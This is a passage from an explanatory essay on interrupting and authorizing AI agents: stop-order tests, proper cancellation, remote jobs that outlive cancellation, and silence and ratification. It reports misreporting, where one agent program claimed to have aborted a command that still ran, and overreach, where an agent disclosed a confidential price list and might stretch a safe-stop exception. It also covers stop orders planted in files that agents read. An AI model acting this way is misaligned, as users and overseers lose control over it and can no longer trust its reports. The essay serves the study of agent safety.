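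In a further test with six models, agents obeyed the order to stop in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of these, and the other five models obeyed in 8 of 100. Software that ended the loop when it detected the order worked in all 120 trials, a result its design guaranteed. Many of these models are old, so current ones may obey more often. The orders also arrived in tool outputs. Under OpenAI's rules, text there has no authority by default. A model may be right to ignore such an order, since otherwise anyone who could edit a file the agent reads could halt it. A user's order to stop should therefore reach the software through a channel that nobody else can write to.

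Stopping the loop isn't always enough, because some of the agent's actions may already be running. Joshi lists what a proper stop should do:

- It starts no new tool calls and sends no new requests to the model.
- It withdraws open permission prompts, so that a late click on "allow" can't run anything.
- It stops any subagents.
- It tells the model only what is true about the unfinished work.

Joshi's own program failed the last of these. When a user interrupted a 30-second command in one mode, the program reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. In Khan's tests of six agent frameworks, reported in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), cancelled or rejected actions could also still take effect.

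Work can also continue on other companies' computers after the user cancels a task. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that puts a job in a remote queue before the user cancels. The cancellation succeeds, the software revokes the agent's access token and the local program exits, but the remote worker can still carry out the job. In their scripted tests, a scheduled action still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped new permissions. The action was blocked in both runs where the receiving service also refused the old permissions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revoking an agent's access should stop its pending work as well as cancel its credentials.

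Stopping immediately can occasionally cause damage, for example by leaving a database half-converted. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent finish the smallest step needed to reach a safe state. An agent could apply this exception too broadly to complete its task, so developers should decide beforehand which steps qualify.

### Slips, silence and approval afterwards

A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, but the user may have mistyped it or forgotten what they said before. An agent should usually obey at once if the new instruction limits what it may do. Suppose that ignoring a real stop would waste 50 minutes of the user's time, and obeying a mistaken one would waste a minute on restarting. The agent should then stop if there is more than about a 2% (1/51) chance that the user meant it.

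An agent should be more cautious when a new instruction allows something an earlier one didn't and the result would be hard to undo. If a user who said to keep all customer records later writes "delete those too", the agent should ask the user to confirm, naming the records and mentioning the earlier instruction. If the user confirms, the agent shouldn't ask again, since people are entitled to change their minds.

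A user's silence is harder to interpret. While an approved task is under way, the user doesn't have to keep repeating the approval, which lasts until the work ends, the approval expires or the user withdraws it. But silence can't approve something new. An agent might write, "I'll also invite last year's customers unless you object." Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user would agree. Suppose also that a user who disagreed would object if they saw the message. If the user has a 20% chance of seeing it in time, silence raises the agent's confidence to only 91.8%, compared with 99.4% if the chance is 95%. Silence is useful evidence only when the agent has good reason to think the user is reading its messages.

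In agency law, approving an unauthorized act after it happens is called ratification. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, ratification gives the act the same effect as if the person had authorized it beforehand. The person must know the important facts, can't accept only part of a single transaction, and can't take away rights that others have acquired in the meantime. Silence can count as ratification if someone who objected would be expected to say so. These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, but the requirement to know the facts is a good one.

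Suppose the agent sends Dana's invitation after the user has removed Dana from the list, and the user replies, "Never mind, that's fine." If the agent didn't mention that the invitation included a confidential price list, the user hasn't accepted that disclosure. Even a fully informed user may accept a finished action because undoing it would be awkward, so the reply is weak evidence that they would have agreed beforehand. Measurements of the agent's reliability should still count the email as over-reach. The permission system should record that the user accepted this one email and ask before the agent writes to Dana again.
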